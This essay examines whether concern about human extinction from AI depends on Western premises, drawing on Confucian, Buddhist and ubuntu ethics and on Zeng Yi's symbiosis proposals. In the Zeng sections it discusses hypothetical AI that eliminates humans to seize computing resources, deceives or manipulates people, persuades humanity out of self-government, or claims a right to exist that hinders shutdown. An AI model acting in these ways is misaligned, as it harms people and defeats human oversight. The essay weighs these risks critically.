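# Confucian, Buddhist and ubuntu ethics on existential risk from AI

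## Does concern about extinction from AI depend on Western moral premises?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People who take it seriously mostly worry about superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability in virtually every cognitive task) combined with a failure of alignment (making an AI system's goals and conduct fit human intentions and values). Critics answer that this worry rests on moral premises from one part of Western philosophy, and that much of the world has no reason to share it. We can test that claim against Confucian ethics, Buddhist ethics and ubuntu, a southern African ethic on which a person becomes a person through other persons. Few writers in these traditions discuss extinction directly, so much of any account of their views on it has to be inferred from their principles.

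An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because future people count and there may be very many of them. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting each person's equally. Totalism is the view that, other things equal, a world with more happy people is better. Someone can give equal weight to everyone alive and still reject totalism. They would want people to be happy but would not mind how many people there are, so they would not count the billions of people never born as part of the loss from extinction.

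Part of the definition of existential risk depends on values. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that whether humanity goes extinct is a question of fact, but judging that a surviving civilisation has squandered its potential requires a standard of value. Two traditions could therefore agree on every fact about the future and still disagree about whether an existential catastrophe had happened.

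### The critics' argument

*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) opens its case with a Jātaka, a Buddhist moral tale. A ripe bael fruit falls on the head of a hare lounging under a palm tree. The hare decides that the earth is ending and bolts. Other hares follow, then deer, boar, buffalo, tigers and elephants, until a lion, who represents the Bodhisattva, tells them not to be afraid. Without the lion, they would have run into the sea and died. The five ethicists see public alarm about AI in roughly the same way, as a dangerous reaction to something harmless.

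They begin with who is raising the alarm. Prominent sources include the technology industry and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible on the best available evidence, along with the longtermists associated with it. Neither group is very representative of humanity. They cite a 2022 article in *Time* that described the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties with a university degree, living in North America or Europe. They also cite a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics documents, in which the United States and Britain accounted for more than a third of the principles and no African or South American country appeared. Because that review covers AI ethics guidance in general, it is better evidence about who writes the guidance than about who fears extinction.

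Jecker and colleagues see a conflict of interest when leaders of AI companies, which profit from AI, also guide public debate about its ethics. They argue that focusing on a far-off apocalypse draws attention away from biased algorithms, misinformation and lost privacy, harms that fall hardest on people who are already disadvantaged. They report that William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that longtermism favours moving resources from the global poor towards preventing extinction. Umbau's *Philosophy Against the Present*, an essay on the foundations of longtermism, gives a starker example. Nicholas Beckstead concluded in a 2013 dissertation that saving a life in a rich country matters substantially more than saving one in a poor country, because richer economies are more innovative and productive and so do more for later generations.

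Jecker and colleagues also examine the speakers' assumptions. They call the utilitarian philosophy in effective altruism and longtermism "characteristically Western". They say many other traditions start moral reasoning from a person's ties to family, friends and community, and don't value those ties by how much they add to total well-being. Such traditions are forms of relational ethics, which starts from relationships and roles rather than from separate individuals or sums of well-being. If "good" means helping one's community, then being told to produce the most good overall may require the wrong actions.

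The last step in the critics' argument concerns epistemic justice, which they define as fairness and inclusion in producing knowledge and in deciding whose beliefs deserve credit. Longtermists present their view as an ethic for everyone. MacAskill asks readers to imagine living through every human life, past and future, and treats that standpoint as the moral point of view. The critics reply that people who speak for all humanity should first consider the rest of humanity's moral philosophies. They see failing to do so as an injustice in how knowledge is produced, whatever policy results.

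The complaint about procedure seems stronger than the charge that the theory is "characteristically Western". A theory can be characteristic of the West and still be correct everywhere. Also, the phrase that Jecker and colleagues quote for the relational view comes from the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's critique of effective altruism, not from a Confucian, Buddhist or African text. Neither point answers the complaint about procedure, because even a true theory can be considered unfairly. But a fair procedure might still conclude that extinction matters a great deal.

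Jecker and colleagues, who criticize longtermism, come close to saying that concern about extinction from AI does not depend on it. They state that longtermism does not logically force anyone to focus on existential risk or adopt "calamity thinking", but they object that longtermists use it to justify doing so. They also want people to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously, alongside present harms and other large dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, without assuming that longtermism is the best response.

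### Three claims inside the concern

A person worried about extinction from AI may hold three separate beliefs, and only the third requires longtermism. The first is that AI could cause human extinction. This is an empirical claim about machines and institutions, which neither Western nor Confucian ethics can settle. The second is that extinction would be terrible. This is a moral claim, but there are many reasons to accept it, starting with the fact that everyone alive would die. The third and most ambitious is that preventing extinction matters more than relieving present harms because so many people could live in the future.

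In Bostrom's arithmetic, almost all the value of reducing extinction risk comes from future people. If the earth stays habitable for another billion years and sustains a billion people at any time, there will be 10^18 years of human life, or about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million, would then save an expected 100 million lives. If we count only the roughly 8 billion people now living, the same reduction would save an expected 80 lives.

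| Cut in the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved, counting 10^16 future people | Expected lives saved, counting 8 billion living people |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth of a percentage point | 100 million | 80 |
| One percentage point | 100 trillion | 80 million |

In the top row, the case for acting is entirely longtermist, since a decent vaccination campaign could save more than 80 lives. In the bottom row, a 1% risk of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths among people already alive, close to the population of Germany. People can find that alarming without holding any view about future generations. The argument is then about whether the evidence shows that the risk is anywhere near 1% and that something can lower it.

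This also limits the force of one of the critics' replies. Jecker and colleagues write that people who never exist because AI has eliminated humanity "are not wronged by never having existed", and many philosophers would agree. If the point is sound, it removes much of the case for the middle column of the table but doesn't affect the case for the right-hand column.

Relational ethics may go further and dispute adding up the value of lives at all. Bostrom explicitly assumes that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or on whether the person already exists. He calls this a simplified version of one class of theories and says that the assumptions could be relaxed. A critic could reject the first assumption. Umbau objects that a theory that counts value in lives has no framework for cultures or communities. Jecker and colleagues,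 drawing on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, add that African solidarity may condemn imposing a sacrifice on one person to help many. On such views, "80 million expected deaths" is the wrong kind of description. A person who refuses to add up deaths can still think that each one is a wrong, and that the end of every family, language and community at once is a loss that the number of deaths does not measure. This is an inference from relational premises, which do not by themselves settle how much effort a modest chance of such a loss deserves.

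In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, Aditya Singh and Vale argue that AI already brings people in the Global South dangers equivalent in magnitude and moral significance to existential risk. Their examples are autonomous weapons that Northern armies use in the Middle East and Africa, automation that threatens call-centre work in the Philippines, and the mining and electronic waste associated with AI hardware. They also draw on Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes a future in which humanity attains advanced technology in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way. Singh and Vale propose that this should cover a future in which humanity escapes a hostile superintelligence but suffers ecological collapse and widespread misery. However, they give no measure to support their claim of equal magnitude, and Bostrom's category requires the damage to be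 permanent. They are also arguing for a broader idea of catastrophe rather than an end to concern about it.

### Western and not utilitarian

Western arguments against extinction are not all utilitarian. Bostrom lists several that don't depend on adding up value. One is Robert Adams's idea that people owe loyalty to the shared project of the human future, which includes their own cultural traditions and their hopes for their grandchildren. Another is a custodian's duty to pass on what earlier generations left.

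In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, the philosopher Stefan Riedener (2021) builds a full case of this kind from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. He considers only extinction that humans bring on themselves without leaving a non-human intelligence as successor, and he gives three reasons against it. First, Aquinas holds that natural inclinations, such as the one to have and raise children, reveal God's plan. Individuals may stay celibate, but the species has a duty to continue, and by dying out it would fail completely and for good. Second, perishing by a technology we could not control would show a lack of humility, because we would have overrated our mastery and accidentally made a decision over life and death that belongs to God. Third, Riedener appeals to the value of humanity. On this view, humans alone among bodily creatures bear God's image, so a universe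 without them lacks a whole kind of goodness, not merely a quantity of it.

In practice, this implies a duty of due care. Aquinas held that a person who kills unintentionally, but carelessly, is in a sense guilty of homicide. Riedener compares humanity's present course to speeding over a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a faculty meeting. He argues that doing what will kill someone in a thousand years is as wrong as doing what will kill someone in a month. Charity may properly favour those who are near, but avoiding extinction falls under the duty not to kill. The same ethic forbids lying or killing to reduce the risk, which answers the critics' fear that people obsessed with extinction might sacrifice the rights of the living.

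Riedener shows that a Western ethic with no utilitarian foundation can support the concern. But his argument should also make the critics uneasy, because he treats the duty as strict and concludes that nobody may weigh it against duties of benevolence such as helping the poor. A utilitarian would at least weigh the two against each other. Reducing extinction risk can thus take priority over present needs even when the argument doesn't depend on the number of future people. The critics could also fairly note that Riedener wrote for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and thanked the participants of a workshop on religion and effective altruism, so his paper does little to widen the range of people in the debate.

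### Are Chinese philosophers less alarmed?

Riedener suggests that people outside Christianity can accept his reasoning if they believe that humanity has a special value. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Bing Song describes traditions in which that belief is doubtful. Song, who directs the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, tries to explain why there has been much less panic about existential risk in China than in the West.

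Part of the explanation is that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place humans at the top of the universe. Classical Chinese thought puts humanity between heaven and earth and closely connected to both, and Daoist lore already has many immortals, so a digital being could be one more kind of super-being. Song also points to a readiness to accept change that goes back to the *I Ching*, the ancient book of changes. All three schools also hold that social good begins with self-cultivation, and many Chinese philosophers conclude that humans may be the core of the problem, since people who do not reflect on their ethics will not build morally sound machines.

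Jecker and colleagues argue that other traditions have gone unheard, whereas Song reports what some heirs of those traditions think. Song's essay describes a mood and offers explanations for it, but it doesn't show that the traditions give no reason for concern. One of the explanations is not ethical, namely that many Chinese philosophers doubt that machine intelligence will exceed human intelligence. If they are wrong about that, they have less reason to be calm, even if their ethics stay the same. Acceptance of change is also an awkward guide to extinction. Song quotes the translator Richard Wilhelm, for whom even the hardest situation lets us "plant the seed for a new situation", but extinction would leave nobody to do this.

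Song nonetheless argues that respect for natural ways of life means AI should be guided and sometimes suppressed, as many philosophers in China advocate. Confucian scholars seem to be the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly or stand in for relatives threaten the family ties on which their ethics is based. These worries are usually about something other than human extinction.

### What surveys can and cannot show

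Public opinion seems at first to support the critics. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* summarises a 2026 survey by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. The United States and Canada had the highest net share of people expecting AI to make society worse, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Respondents in Nigeria were the most hopeful, followed by those in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

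Those four hopeful countries share no moral tradition, but all are developing economies, and Zhang and Johnson report that optimism in such places often goes with an expectation of growth and opportunity. Opinion in other polls doesn't split neatly between East and West either. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) finds that young people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya are, like Americans, among the more concerned, and that there is much less concern in China. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2023 poll in which nervousness about AI was lowest in Japan, Korea and Eastern Europe. They suggest that it may reveal a Western bias towards the negative, but Eastern Europe does not fit that explanation well.

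Poll results also depend on the question. Asking whether AI will improve society doesn't measure concern about extinction, and even the results of extinction polls vary with their wording. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of American adults told the pollster YouGov in October 2025 that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. But when YouGov asked people in several Western countries to choose the three most likely causes of extinction from a list, only 9 to 16% included robots or AI, and far more chose nuclear war, according to YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*. So Western publics do not uniformly share the fear that critics attribute to Western philosophy.

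Even perfect polling would not fully show what a tradition implies about extinction from AI, because that depends on the tradition's principles and how they apply to a case most respondents have never thought through. Similarly, a survey of Italian Catholics on contraception would be poor evidence of what Aquinas taught.

### Common interests and rival definitions

Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, appeals to shared interest rather than moral theory in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026). He argues that China and the United States should cooperate because both want to survive, which is about as culturally neutral as a premise can be. He proposes a joint committee to maintain indicators of dangerous behaviour in AI models, joint tracking of AI agents built by malicious groups, and freer academic exchange. His example of such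 exchange is a panel on Capitol Hill on 29 April 2026, at which Senator Bernie Sanders brought two American researchers together with Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi, a Beijing scientist who has warned of existential risk. But Wong does not claim to derive anything from Confucian ethics, and he calls the longtermist literature "highly instructive". His argument is therefore better evidence that the concern has spread beyond the West than that it arose there independently.

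In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an essay from Tsinghua University, Dong (2025) restates the criticism to explain why a shared interest in survival has produced so little cooperation. Dong argues that defining AI risk has become a contest for power. In this account, American talk of existential risk from "frontier models" presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe's talk of trustworthy AI extends its regulatory expertise, and China's description of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. Dong thus examines who gains from the concern, including China, rather than whose ethics it reflects, which is the question Jecker and colleagues ask. Dong adds that acknowledging that definitions of risk are constructed "doesn't mean denying reality". A definition that serves its author's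 interests can still identify a real danger, and Dong considers technical research and practical safeguards essential.

### The premise that the danger is remote

The debate has changed most since 2024 on whether AI poses an ongoing or imminent catastrophic risk. Jecker and colleagues relied on a 2008 concession from the opposing side, in which Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković wrote that AI was "not an ongoing or imminent global catastrophic risk". People close to the technology now speak very differently. Wong cites an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's founders, of a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades. SmarterArticles reports that in September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and said publicly that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, a senior safety researcher at one of the two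 largest AI companies put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten.

These are personal judgements, and many informed people do not share them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with little support, and little attention to infrastructure, politics or corporate power. They ran their literature search in September 2024, so the review does not cover later work. In a survey described in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. Researchers who ranked it below other worries may still think it quite possible, but the figure is evidence that the profession is not in panic.

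The conflict-of-interest objection also applies less well to the newer warnings. It was aimed at executives who profit from the technology they call dangerous, and a researcher who quits such a company to criticise it has different incentives. Critics can no longer assume that the danger is remote on the grounds that the people they criticise say so. If the chance of extinction were one in ten within a decade, the expected toll would be about 800 million people, nearly all alive today and most living outside the West.

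## What do Confucian ethics and Zeng Yi's idea of symbiosis say about AI catastrophe?

Confucian ethics goes back to Confucius, who taught in China around 500 BCE, and starts from relationships such as those between parent and child or ruler and minister. Confucian philosophers have written much about technology and future generations, but very little about human extinction. Zeng Yi, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has written directly about existential risk from AI, and draws on the Confucian ideal of harmony among many other ideas.

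In *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, Seok (2024) sorts recent Confucian work on AI into four discussions: the limits of machines such as care robots, the openness of Chinese thought to AI, the dominance of Western values in AI design, and Confucian principles for improving that design. Seok mentions existential threat only as background, as a fear held by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. One philosopher in the survey, Bin Song (not the Bing Song of the Berggruen Institute), argues that people with the holistic outlook of the Chinese traditions need not see AI as a threat.

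### How Pak-Hang Wong judges a technology

In *Dao, Harmony and Personhood*, Pak-Hang Wong (2011) builds a Confucian ethics of technology on three ideas. The first is dao, the "way", which orders the universe and includes the way humans should live. Western theories typically separate what is right to do from what makes a life good, and rank one above the other. Wong argues that Confucians do neither, because dao is the source of both. People realise dao by cultivating their characters, so a Confucian asks how a technology will shape its users' characters, as well as whether they may use it.

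Harmony (he) is an ideal in which different parties adjust to one another so that all can flourish. Confucian texts compare it to cooking, music and health, in which each element has its own role and none overpowers the rest. Harmony requires differences, so it is distinct from sameness. It also excludes unprincipled compromise, in which a party avoids conflict by giving up its proper role. Because circumstances keep changing, the parties must keep adjusting.

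Wong's third idea is personhood. In the Confucian view, humans become persons by learning to fulfil their roles towards others, and they can lose that status. For example, a parent who gives a child no love or guidance is "merely a beast".

These ideas lead Wong to judge technologies by how they affect people's roles. To assess online friendship, he would ask what friends owe each other and whether the medium helps them meet those obligations. In *Why Confucianism Matters in Ethics of Technology*, he adds a test based on ritual (li), which covers everything from funerals to the way one receives a guest. Ritual gives a community a shared code for recognising respect and care, and practising it trains people's feelings. A care robot could pass this test if its gestures fit the community's ways of showing care and the patient takes them as care. Designers could also use technology to teach manners,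 as with a proposed mobile phone that shouts back when its owner talks too loudly in public.

None of these works contains an argument about extinction from AI. Wong comes closest in the manuscript of the chapter on ritual, which mentions existential risks as an example of "rare, one-off scenarios" open to a criticism by the philosopher Joel Kupperman. Kupperman objected that "big moment ethics" studies dramatic dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and leaves most of daily life unexamined. Wong does not raise extinction in Görlach's interview *Technology, AI and ethics*, where he names two kinds of ethical problem with AI: the replacement of human beings, and the effects of its use, such as discrimination and lost privacy.

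Kupperman's criticism of big-moment ethics does little to weaken concern about extinction, because he faulted it for being incomplete, and some big moments can still be important. An AI catastrophe could also result from thousands of ordinary working days on which engineers skipped tests and officials ignored problems, rather than from a single dramatic choice. An ethics of roles offers plenty of guidance on that kind of everyday conduct. Wong does not draw this conclusion, but his principles seem to support it.

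### A technology that affects the whole planet

Wong's work on climate engineering is a better guide to how he might approach such a risk. Climate engineering means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change, for instance by injecting sulphate particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. Critics such as Clive Hamilton say this would be playing God, because it takes humans beyond their rightful place. Wong replies in *Confucian Environmental Ethics, Climate Engineering and the "Playing God" Argument* that Confucians do not accept this boundary, because they see humanity and heaven as continuous. In their view, nature has no moral capacities of its own, and humans must step in when it fails. Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BCE, praised the hero Yu, who dredged the land and led the floodwaters to the sea so that people could leave their tree nests and caves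 and live on the plains.

Large-scale intervention is therefore not wrong in itself, but Wong sets three conditions. The research must go together with cultivating virtue, the people in charge must be virtuous enough, and the intervention must support the climate system without replacing or dominating it. Very few people are deeply virtuous, so he doubts that Confucians would agree to engineer the climate in practice. He also thinks they would insist on changing the behaviour that caused the problem. In Mencius's story, the wild beasts later returned because cruel rulers turned farmland into parks and ponds.

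Wong does not apply these conditions to AI, but they are easy to extend to it. Building a superintelligence would not be hubris merely because it is such a large step, so this view supports the charge of overreach less than Riedener's Thomism does. A Confucian would ask about the character of the builders, and whether the machine would complement human activity or take it over. A superintelligence that ran everything would fail the harmony test even if it kept every human healthy and amused, because people would have few real roles left to fulfil. If that situation were permanent, it could count as a catastrophe.

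The conditions are less useful to a government that has to choose between imperfect developers. They rule out almost all of them, and they provide no way to measure how much worse a 1% chance of disaster is than a 0.1% chance.

### What the living owe to people not yet born

A Confucian could accept all this and still wonder why it matters whether there are any humans in 500 years. Hourdequin and Wong (David B. Wong, a different philosopher) offer an answer based on gratitude in *Confucianism and Intergenerational Ethics* (2021). They see people as members of networks that stretch across time as well as space. People can honour their parents by raising their own children well, and thank past generations by making sure that future ones can flourish. *Intergenerational Ethics and Sustainability* (2024) likewise treats a community as lasting through time, with projects that its generations share.

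We can infer that if humanity dies out, its last generation will have failed to pass on everything its forebears left it. The size of that failure doesn't depend on how many people might have lived, because one billion descendants could receive the inheritance just as well as ten billion. The argument therefore gives a reason to prevent extinction without supporting totalism.

Hu, in *Moral Motivation for Future Generations, Naturally*, doubts that gratitude is enough to motivate concern for future generations, because descendants may reject what their ancestors hand down. Han Feizi, a critic of the early Confucians who died in 233 BCE, mocked people who followed the ancient sages, since nobody in his day would still build a nest in a tree. Hu also raises a problem of "loss of continuity". The relational approach extends our concern along a chain of relationships, but every community eventually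 dies out, and the chain ends with it.

Hu instead starts from the emotions that Mencius thought all humans share. Anyone who sees a child about to fall into a well feels alarm and an urge to help. Mencius called such feelings "sprouts" of virtue and listed four, which are compassion, shame, deference and a sense of right and wrong. He also tried to get King Xuan, who had pitied an ox, to feel the same for his own subjects. Hu compares future people to those subjects, who were remote from the king and had no way to bargain with him. We can care about future people even if we share no culture with them, because they will have feelings like ours. Xunzi, another early Confucian, held that morality comes from education and ritual. Hu thinks shared emotions are a firmer basis, because rituals change and those of one age may mean little to the next.

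Hu is discussing the end of communities and cultures, which differs from human extinction. When a culture vanishes, shared emotion gives its last members a reason to care about the strangers who come after them, but nobody would come after the last humans. Mencian compassion responds to somebody in danger, so it clearly condemns a catastrophe that kills everyone alive at the time, including children not yet born today. It is much less clear that this compassion gives us a reason to regret that later people never exist.

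Gratitude seems to give a stronger reason to prevent extinction, because nobody can pass on an inheritance without an heir. Hu's objection shows that gratitude is of little use to a community whose end is certain. But while people can still avoid extinction, their debt of gratitude is a reason to do so. Neither Hu nor Hourdequin and Wong make this comparison, which is an inference from their principles.

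### Zeng Yi's symbiotic society

Zeng Yi uses "symbiosis" to mean a lasting, mutually beneficial coexistence of humans, other natural life and advanced AI. In *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, Zeng, Lu and Sun (2023) imagine a society with at least nine forms of life: humans, animals, plants, artificial general intelligence (AGI, which matches humans in every cognitive ability), superintelligence, technologically augmented humans, digital copies of humans, artificial animals and artificial plants.

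The principles treat AGI and superintelligence as living beings and assign duties to both AI and humans. AI must obey the law, not harm humans, and protect its own existence only if this does not endanger others. Humans must respect AI's privacy and not do to other forms of life what they would not want done to themselves. They must not threaten the survival of AGI and superintelligence for their own benefit, unless these systems pose "an extreme existential risk to human existence".

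This exception puts human survival first, but it doesn't specify how likely the disaster must be or who decides. It could also come too late, because a superintelligence dangerous enough to meet the condition might be able to stop anyone from acting on it.

In the undated slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng proposes moving from "risk prevention" to "optimizing symbiosis". On one slide, Zeng pictures future AI as a Confucian junzi (an exemplary person), a Daoist zhenren (a person of pure soul), a Buddha and a bearer of ubuntu. But on other slides, Zeng insists that humans keep meaningful control and warns that an AI able to evolve might change its goals and destroy humans without their noticing.

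Confucians disagree about whether a machine could be a junzi. Confucius said a junzi is not a vessel, meaning a tool with a limited use, and Seok reports that many scholars therefore consider Confucian AI an oxymoron. Virtues such as benevolence develop through particular relationships, and a program has no parents or neighbours. Seok still thinks developers could train AI to recognise the duties of a role such as adviser or companion.

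### Building a conscience

*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) turns this vision into a research programme with two parts. The first is external oversight, in which automated tests detect where the system's values differ from human ones, interpretable methods trace the cause, and humans make the final decision. The second aims to give the system its own motivation to behave well. Developers would first give it a sense of self, including an awareness of how its actions affect others. They would build on this by adding an ability to infer what others feel, and then empathy.

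Zeng and colleagues draw on the Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529) to explain why the second half is needed. Wang summed up his teaching in four sentences: the mind in itself has neither good nor evil; both appear when it forms intentions; conscience tells them apart; and moral practice means doing good and removing evil. Zeng and colleagues say that, similarly, an AI has neither good nor evil before training, and training on human data gives it both. Developers then use human feedback to teach it the difference. They argue that this cannot produce real moral knowledge, because knowing requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and only something with a self can think.

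The last step is the weakest, and it comes from Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", not from Wang. Descartes argued from thinking to the existence of a thinker, which doesn't show that engineers must give a machine a self before it can think. Even if they must, safety depends on what the system does, so one that behaved well without understanding why would be safer than one that understood good and evil perfectly and chose evil.

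Zeng has recently emphasised the danger in public. In a lecture summarised in Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025), he said that current AI already poses substantive threats to humanity. His hypothetical example was an AI that is ordered to complete a computation whatever the consequences and eliminates humans to monopolise computing resources. In *Superintelligence development* (2026), a China Daily interview, he said that people hope superintelligence will be "superaltruistic" but that it might turn out "super-malevolent". He wants developers to put safety first even when they worry that it will reduce a model's capabilities. He also calls for an effective international institution to coordinate governance, and would accept slower progress to avoid an irreversible disaster.

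Zeng therefore shares the concern about extinction, and in these texts he never bases it on the number of people who might live in the future. This counts against the claim that the concern needs longtermist premises. The texts are weaker evidence that Confucianism leads to the concern on its own, because the 2025 paper also relies on Western work, including Bostrom's book on superintelligence and a 2023 public statement on AI risk.

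### Would a superintelligence be kind?

The 2023 principles argue, optimistically, that because a superintelligence surpasses humans in social intelligence, it will probably surpass them in empathy and altruism too. But it is possible to work out what someone feels without caring about it, as a successful swindler does. Zeng and colleagues accept much of this objection in 2025. They note that an AI could use its understanding of other minds to deceive and manipulate people, and they cite a study in which language models induced false beliefs in other agents.

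Zeng and colleagues propose building care for others into AI. They say that morality in mammals began with care for offspring and spread to mates, kin and larger groups. In their view, developers should likewise teach AI as they would a child, while it is still weak enough to control. The evidence so far comes from early experiments in which artificial agents put others' interests ahead of their own in dilemmas. Those experiments cannot show that the disposition would survive once a system far more capable than its teachers began improving itself. A sense of self might even increase the danger by giving the system something to protect. Zeng and colleagues expect AGI to ask for a right to exist, which could make it harder to switch off.

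Zeng also thinks that the outcome depends on how humans behave. In the Yenching lecture he compared humans under a superintelligence to ants under humans, and asked whether people who fear such an AI have ever thought of protecting ants. The 2025 paper argues that the way people live with nature and with AI will determine how a superintelligence treats them. Song reports a similar view, that humans are the core of the problem. The paper's prediction is shaky. An AI could learn contempt for weaker creatures from human records, but the paper also expresses the hope that superintelligence will discard human biases and selfishness. If it does, how we have treated ants should matter less.

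The paper says there is "no guarantee" of harmony. It claims only that if humans and AI shape their values together, a superintelligence will have good reasons to live peacefully with us. Those reasons would protect us only if the superintelligence acted on them.

### What if human values have to change?

Ordinary alignment tries to make AI follow human values. Zeng and colleagues want both humans and AI to change, and see no reason why a superintelligence would keep to conventional human values. The changes they ask of humans are fairly modest: more respect for other life, no prejudice against AI, new laws, and responsibility for what we create. Human values have also improved before, and an AI that locked in the morality of 1800 would have been a disaster.

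But if both human and machine values can change, agreement between them no longer shows that the AI is safe. Suppose an extremely persuasive superintelligence convinces people over 50 years that they don't need to govern themselves. Human and machine values would then match perfectly. That could be an existential catastrophe even though everyone survived. People whose standards had shifted in this way might not notice that they had lost anything.

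Zeng has a partial reply. The 2023 principles require AI to respect human values and people's right to make their own choices, and the 2025 paper leaves the final decision to humans. These safeguards would block open coercion. They would work less well against persuasion, because the humans making the final decision would be the ones whose values had changed. Pak-Hang Wong's account of harmony suggests a further limit that Zeng does not use. If harmony excludes compromises that suppress a party's proper role, humans should refuse any change of values that removes their role in deciding how to live.

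### Does harmony add anything to alignment?

The idea of harmony adds little to the engineering of AI alignment, but it helps more in deciding what to aim at. Automated testing, interpretability and human oversight are standard tools of alignment research, and a laboratory could try to build empathy into AI without drawing on Confucian ethics. An AI that perfectly obeyed one company or government would be aligned with somebody's intentions, but if its owners used it to dominate everyone else, the result would not be harmonious. Wang and Wong (2021), in *Epilogue*, describe the goal of Confucian ethics of technology as "harmonious technology" and harmonious practices, which applies to the people who use a machine as well as to the machine.

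Zeng's version also gives AI a moral claim of its own. If AGI and superintelligence are alive, as he believes they will be, it would be a moral disaster too if humans survived by wiping out harmless digital minds. That follows from his principles, although he doesn't put it in those terms. This view makes safety harder, because people who believe a system has a right to live may hesitate to shut it down when they have only uncertain evidence that it is dangerous.

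Harmony also requires that no party dominate the others, which is hard to achieve when one party is better than the rest at everything. Confucianism offers the benevolent ruler, who shares the people's joys and worries, as a model for good relations between unequals. Under a superintelligence, humans would be in roughly the same position as King Xuan's subjects, with little bargaining power and dependent on the ruler's compassion. But Mencius could appeal to compassion the king already felt, while Zeng would first have to build it into the AI.

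## Would Buddhist ethics count human extinction as a catastrophe?

Buddhists try to extend compassion to every being that can suffer, which seems to give them a reason to condemn human extinction. But the Buddha also taught that ordinary life is itself the problem, which makes it less obvious what would be wrong with its ending.

Buddhist practice aims to end duhkha, which means suffering or unsatisfactoriness. Even fortunate people experience it, because pleasures fade and cravings return. Traditional Buddhists don't think death ends duhkha, because they believe in samsara, a cycle in which beings are reborn as humans, animals, gods or inhabitants of hell. They trace duhkha to the delusion that each of us has a lasting self. In their view a person is only a series of physical and mental events, and anyone who fully absorbs this awakens and leaves the cycle. A bodhisattva seeks awakening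 for everyone's sake and stays in the cycle to lead others out.

### Impartial ethics outside the West

Jecker and colleagues contrast Western utilitarianism with traditions that start from family and community. Buddhism doesn't fit this contrast well. Calvin Baker, in *Buddhism and effective altruism* (2022), compares effective altruism with Indian Buddhist philosophy from roughly the first to the eighth century CE, and finds that both are concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings. In Theravada, the oldest surviving branch of Buddhism, a principal virtue is impartiality, which means giving nobody's welfare, including your own, more importance than anyone else's.

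Baker nonetheless does not consider early Buddhist ethics utilitarian. The early texts recommend compassion chiefly because cultivating it helps free the practitioner from duhkha, whereas a utilitarian recommends it for its effects on the world.

Mahayana, the branch that made the bodhisattva its ideal, comes much closer to utilitarianism. The eighth-century Indian monk Shantideva argued that sufferings belong to nobody, because there are no selves to own them, and that "they must be warded off simply because they are suffering". He wanted bodhisattvas to give up a small benefit to bring about a greater one. He thought the boundaries between persons, which utilitarians are often criticized for ignoring when they add up well-being, were only a convention.

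Shantideva may still not have been a utilitarian. He wrote devotional verse to inspire his readers, and scholars can also read it as praise of compassion as a virtue, or as a description of how the world looks to someone who no longer sees it from the viewpoint of a self. Baker adds that on some Buddhist accounts the universe contains infinitely many beings, so no finite good deed can change the total amount of suffering, yet bodhisattvas cheerfully vow to save them all. This is weak evidence against a utilitarian reading, since utilitarians also took a long time to notice the problem. On any of these readings, Shantideva defended impartial concern for everyone about a thousand years before Jeremy Bentham did so in England.

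### Rebirth, pessimism and optimism

If rebirth is real, most good works achieve less than they seem to. Someone given a bed net that prevents malaria has a better life, but then dies, is reborn and faces duhkha again. Even a worldly utopia would only resemble the Buddhist heavens, whose gods eventually die and are reborn elsewhere. Help that doesn't bring anyone closer to awakening is ineffective in the long run, which Baker calls the "samsaric futility problem". Extinction is equally futile, because the dead would be reborn somewhere other than Earth. A traditional Buddhist therefore has no reason to welcome extinction, but would not see it as final either.

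Many contemporary Buddhists doubt rebirth, and without it death does end a person's duhkha. Strong pessimists hold that life contains nothing good, so the universe can at best be neutral. If they also reject rebirth, they must conclude that the best outcome would be the permanent end of all sentient life. Baker considers this implication a decisive reason to reject strong pessimism, and also does not think strong pessimism is the best reading of Buddhism. The Buddha denied that awakened people cease to exist at death, early texts call their state the greatest bliss, and Shantideva wished all beings immeasurably long and happy lives.

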